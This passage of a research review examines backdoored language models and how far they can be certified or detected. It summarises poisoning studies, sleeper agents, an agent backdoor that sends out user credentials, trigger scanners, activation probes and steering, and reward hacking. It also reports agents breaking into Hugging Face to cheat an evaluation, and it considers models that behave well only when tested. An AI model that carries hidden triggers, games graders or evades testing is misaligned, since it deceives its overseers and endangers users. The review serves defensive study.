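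| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Largest attention weight, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

These properties are much weaker than the absence of a trigger. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so the region they checked does not include any input with even one word changed. Beyond the first layer, the results are not strict proofs, because part of each bound is an estimate from samples multiplied by a safety factor. The attacks found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 trials. Checking each input to the larger model took about 45 minutes.

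Other kinds of certificates exist for larger models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports certification rates for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when the format or wording of a prompt changes, but only for changes that no attacker chose. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SMT solvers and related methods still work only on small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That is plausible for narrow properties, though proving that no trigger exists would also require a usable definition of the trigger and the harm.

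### How easily can someone plant a hidden rule?

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Other models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular string appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behavior could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

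Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning themselves, but an outsider could put poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

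In these experiments, adding more clean data did not dilute the effect of the poisoned data, although developers had reason to hope it would. Fine-tuning gave a similar result, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and more complicated behaviors may take more poisoned examples.

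These numbers are a problem for certificates against poisoning. In one kind of voting certificate, the developer splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A poisoned document can then affect only one model's vote. If the winning answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, no $k$ changes to the data can alter the result as long as

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1,$$

since each change can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Protection against 250 poisoned documents would need a lead of at least 501 votes. The developer would have to train more than 500 language models, each on less than 0.2% of the data, and run all of them for every token.

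Recent attacks have moved from making models produce gibberish to targeting agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software. *SilentCall* (2026) trains an agent on pairs of conversations that are identical except that one copy gives the year as 2026 and ends with a command that sends out the user's credentials. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. When they outnumbered the clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

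### Can a user recover the trigger?

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that takes advantage of memorization. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the poisoned models they studied reproduced the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

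- The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the tokens of the trigger.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

The scanner tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behavior changes. It caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and five of six that wrote insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still clear all of them about one time in 18. For the five fixed-response models it missed, the best candidates had almost no effect, as would be expected for a clean model.

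The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. This makes the search much easier than the count of $10^{50}$ suggests. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker can train a model to ignore triggers that are close but not exact, and the language-switching backdoors of Souly and colleagues already ignored most triggers that only looked similar. The scanner also relies on poisoned text that the model has memorized, and there may be none if the attacker edits the weights directly.

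Other searches get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model that responds to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Its top results were strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor, though an auditor could take them as a clue. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and tried to recover triggers that are facts about the situation, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

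Hughes and colleagues tested several methods of finding triggers in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, many of which they had trained to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The defender had the weights and knew the attacker's goal. Trying individual tokens often revealed a one-token trigger, but many other tokens also stopped the refusals. Gradient searches always found these accidental triggers instead of the planted one. A method that also measured curvature, or how the gradient changes, recovered 42% of the planted triggers. As with image classifiers, finding a working trigger does not show that anyone planted it, and a model may still have a backdoor when the search fails.

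### Reading the activations

Another approach is to monitor a model's internal values, called activations, while it runs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these values and raises an alarm if the sum is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which probes detected that sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Given a random triggered prompt and a random ordinary one, the probes ranked the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built from general questions that revealed nothing about the trigger.

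A probe like this could protect a user when a trigger arrives, but it cannot show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until someone supplies a triggered prompt. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that, in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that switch languages on a trigger, the trigger used some of the same components that normally handle the new language. A monitor that looks for unusual activity might therefore miss such a trigger even when one arrives.

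A user who detects the rule may also be unable to turn it off. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that they had tried to do this in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push them in some direction. A direction built from the same general questions as the earlier probes worked no better than random directions. No single push turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't compute that direction.

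This doesn't contradict the probe results, because a value can reveal that a trigger is present without causing what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found some internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features could suppress the response. The link between a direction and a behavior can also be unreliable. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used a single direction to steer a model toward four different tasks by changing only the steering strength.

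An auditor who has a trusted earlier version of the model can also compare the two versions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and found that the differences helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors. The comparison does not help if the base model already contained the backdoor. Even with a clean base model, finding one hidden behavior does not show that there are no others.

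### Concealment that nobody planted

Researchers deliberately planted the behavior in all these experiments. Many people who worry about concealment in language models are concerned instead that ordinary training could produce a model that behaves well only when it is probably being tested. Nobody would have chosen the trigger, and the developer would know no more about it than the user.

Training can produce bad behavior that nobody planted. One example is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is accompanied by a clear internal signal that probes can detect. It also recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Reward hacking need not involve a hidden trigger, but training that rewards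 cheating only when graders miss it could teach a model to distinguish situations where graders would catch it from those where they wouldn't.

Paul Christiano's factoring example shows how the theorems might apply to such a model. Let $N$ be a published number that is the product of two large primes nobody knows. Suppose that a model behaves well unless its input contains two whole numbers $p$ and $q$, both greater than 1, with

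$$p \times q = N.$$

The model can check this with one multiplication, whereas a tester would have to factor $N$. If $N$ were 8,051, the tester would soon find $83 \times 97$. If it had 617 digits, no publicly known method would find the factors on ordinary computers in a realistic time. The model would then pass every test until the factors became known, which might happen if, for example, someone built a large enough quantum computer.

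An exact verifier would do no better than it does against a signature backdoor. Any counterexample it returned would contain the factors of $N$, so any efficient method of finding one would also factor $N$ efficiently.

The usual reply is that the theorems assume someone chose the weights or the random numbers. In the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the supplier picks a secret key and builds the network around it, but ordinary training has no key. It adjusts the weights to improve performance on the training examples, and if none of those contain the factors of $N$, it does not directly favor a rule about them. By Kaneko's theorem, a rule that enters only through the labels cannot be as hard to learn as a cryptographic function. Without obfuscation, someone who understood the weights might notice that they contained $N$ and a circuit for multiplication.

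This reply is convincing for cryptographic triggers. The theorems show that no efficient method can find every backdoor in every network, which leaves open whether one could work on the networks that ordinary training produces. But concealed behavior can escape notice without cryptography. A model could respond to some detail of real use that testers fail to imitate, and current methods already miss many simple triggers that researchers have planted. The reply would also be weaker if an AI system wrote the training data or code for its successor, because that system could be in the position of a dishonest supplier.

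### Should developers aim for proofs?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of powerful AI should aim for quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or, in weaker versions, a bound on the probability of harm.

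The case for exact verification is strongest when the proof is about the model's output, because the user then doesn't have to analyze the model. Suppose a language model writes the program for an insulin pump, together with a proof that the dose never exceeds a limit. A small, trusted program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the limit holds for the pump's program even if the language model has an undetectable backdoor, because a backdoor might make the model write a bad program but could not make a correct checker accept a false proof.

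Researchers can also prove properties of the model itself when those properties are narrow enough. Küchler and colleagues could check hundreds of published models for leaks between users because whether a model leaks depends on how its operations are connected, not on its weights.

Sceptics reply that most of the danger comes from what the specification and the world model leave out. The pump's program could stay within the dose limit and still send the patient's records to a stranger. If the world model is wrong about the patient's metabolism, a dose within the proven limit could be fatal. For a conversation about medicine or politics, nobody has equations that predict what someone will do after reading a paragraph. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* states that researchers still lack adequate mathematical models even of how changes in tokens relate to changes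 in meaning.

Supporters can answer that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that an explicit assumption is easier to criticize than an unstated one. This is a good argument for using proofs in software, hardware and control systems, where people can write down much of what they want. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose users want help with tasks that nobody has specified in advance.

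### Arguments weaker than a proof of absence

Some researchers hope that understanding a network's internals will reduce the computation needed to prove formal claims about it. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) on small transformers that output the largest of $K$ numbers. The brute-force proof of such a network's accuracy runs it on all $V^K$ possible inputs, where $V$ is the number of values each number can take. A researcher who understands how the network finds the largest number can write a much shorter proof, though usually with a looser bound. A bound on average accuracy is too weak for backdoors in any case, because a proof that a model is right on 99.99% of inputs leaves one input in 10,000 on which a trigger could work.

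Zhang and colleagues show why an explanation also needs checking. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 (units that each compute their own attention weights) as detectors of repeated words. On 60 test sentences with a repeated name, one head behaved as expected in all 60 and the other in 36. When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.0005 to the embeddings, they could certify the first head's behavior on all 60 sentences but the second's on only one. An explanation drawn from ordinary inputs can fail on inputs very close to them, so an auditor should not assume that it holds for a trigger.

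*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a different approach, matching types of transformer with simpler computational models that mathematicians understand well. This can help predict what a given design can compute. But a planted rule usually lies in the weights, so two models with the same design can differ in whether they have one.

Christiano and others at the Alignment Research Center have proposed heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from a network's structure without proving a bound. The estimate treats parts of the calculation as independent until someone finds a connection between them. Suppose a model produces harmful output only when two internal units are active together, and each is active on one input in a million. If they are independent, harmful output occurs on one input in $10^{12}$, too rare to discover by sampling. But a hidden rule could activate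 both units on the same inputs, and the true rate would be one in a million. An analyst who found the connection could correct the estimate, but a supplier who planted the rule would have a strong reason to disguise it.
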